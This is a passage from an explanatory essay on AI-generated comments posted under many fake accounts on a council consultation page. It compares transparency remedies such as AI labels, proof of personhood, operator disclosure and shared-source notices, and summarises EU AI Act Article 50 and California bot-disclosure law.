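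In most of the experiments on text, however, a label made little difference to persuasion, so hiding the AI may gain little. If the AI is exposed, readers may also skip later true comments, many of which would be by residents who had hidden nothing. Suppose that a label would lead 20 of every 100 readers to skip a true comment, and that hiding the AI keeps all 20. Suppose too that there is a 10% chance of exposure, after which 50 of every 100 readers would skip each later true comment on the page. The expected loss is five readers per later comment, so four later comments cancel the gain.

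Concealing the AI could do more good than harm if the information is urgent, discovery is unlikely and few people will use the page again. But operators would decide for themselves that they meet these conditions, and even those whose information is wrong usually believe it is accurate. Readers can't check whether an operator was justified, because they don't know there is an operator.

The operator can usually pass on the fact without using a false name. The comment could link to the fire brigade's letter, or a resident who has read the letter could post the comment and answer for it. The operator could also leave the comment unsigned, which hides the AI but at least doesn't invent a neighbour. Even a successful argument for hiding the AI behind one account wouldn't justify using forty.

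### Four remedies

Proposals for "transparency" can mean telling readers quite different things. The table compares four of them.

| Remedy | What readers learn | Harm it reduces | Cost to privacy and anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | An AI wrote the words | Mistaking AI text for a person's experience or promise | Low for operators, but people who need writing help must reveal it |
| Proof that each account belongs to one person | No person is behind two accounts | False headcounts | Somebody must check who people are, even if readers never see their names |
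| Disclosure of the operator | Who is behind an account and, ideally, what they want | Hidden selection of facts, and having nobody to question | High for people who have good reason to speak anonymously |
| Display of shared sources | How many accounts have a common operator or rely on the same evidence | Counting repetition as independent agreement | The platform must track and link accounts |

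An AI label informs people only if they notice it. In *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), researchers ran bot accounts in a community of climate change deniers and disclosed this on the accounts' profiles, but not on each post. They acknowledge that some members may not have realised the accounts were bots. A label directly above a conversation is easier to notice. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 98% of the people who were shown one remembered it. But 29.5% of the people who weren't shown one also reported seeing one, perhaps because they knew they were talking to a chatbot and assumed there had been a label.

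Labels that a platform adds automatically can also be wrong. One viewer in the *Unspectacular Feed* study asked what would happen if the system mistook real content for AI. On a consultation page, a false label would make readers doubt that a resident wrote their own comment. General suspicion casts the same doubt on all residents, but the label would carry the platform's authority.

The second remedy, often called proof of personhood, would limit the street operator to one account, so the page would show 31 to 30 instead of 70 to 30. The check would not reveal who wrote the text, so thirty residents who consulted the same chatbot would all pass, as they should if the council is counting people. Readers need not see anyone's name, because a trusted body could confirm that someone is a real person and let them post under a pseudonym. But that body might still be able to link the pseudonym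 to the person, and people without the right documents could be shut out. An operator could also pay real people to lend their accounts.

Disclosing the operator helps most with selective facts, because readers who know that a campaign for the closure chose what to post can look for the bus times. The loss of privacy seems easy to justify for a company or a campaign group, but harder for the shop assistant whose employer opposes the closure. A rule could require names only from operators who run several accounts or act for an organisation, which would exempt the shop assistant and still cover the forty accounts.

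The last remedy is a notice that names no one, such as "One operator runs these 40 accounts." It would correct both the headcount and the impression of separate judgments. Readers often fail to discount a shared source even when they can see it, so it would be better if the page also counted the 40 accounts as one in its total. Finding the links is difficult. A platform has to compare internet addresses, timing and writing style, and this monitoring could reveal that two pseudonyms belong to the same person. It could also wrongly link people, such as a family that shares one connection or members of a group who submit their comments together.

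A remedy can apply to only some of what appears on a page. For example, a council could let anyone offer facts and arguments under any name, and ask for proof of residence only from people who want their views counted. The shop assistant could then argue for the closure publicly under a pseudonym and have the council count their view in private.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Among other things, it requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers are the companies or bodies that develop AI systems and supply them or put them into use under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) expressly include social media bots among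 these systems. According to the guidelines, AI agents must also disclose on whose behalf they are acting, which goes beyond an AI label and towards disclosure of the operator. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Another duty requires deployers, who use AI systems under their own authority, to disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a human has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The duty also doesn't apply to individuals who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

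Providers must also mark AI output in a form that machines can detect. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. That grace period has just ended. According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, breaching Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

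Under these rules, the thirty residents who consult a chatbot for personal reasons have nothing to disclose. An AI agent that answers neighbours on its own would have to identify itself and the person behind it. A campaign firm that pastes forty AI-written comments into the council's form is a harder case. The rule on direct interaction probably doesn't apply, because a person is passing on the text. The rule on public-interest text might apply, unless the firm reviews the comments and takes editorial responsibility for them, which seems difficult to do under forty invented names.

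The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of researchers who test whether people can tell an AI's speech from a human's. A covert experiment like the one on Reddit might qualify too, though research ethics and data protection law would still apply.

California's law is narrower. According to CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025), it forbids using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of a communication. It applies only when the aim is to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election, and a bot's user can comply by disclosing the bot. The forty comments would probably fall outside the law because a consultation is neither a sale nor an election, and because it would be hard to show an intent to deceive people about the content when every statement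 is true.

The state Assembly passed AB 410, a bill to amend that law, by 77 votes to 2 on 3 June 2025, but a Senate committee held it back on 29 August (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025).
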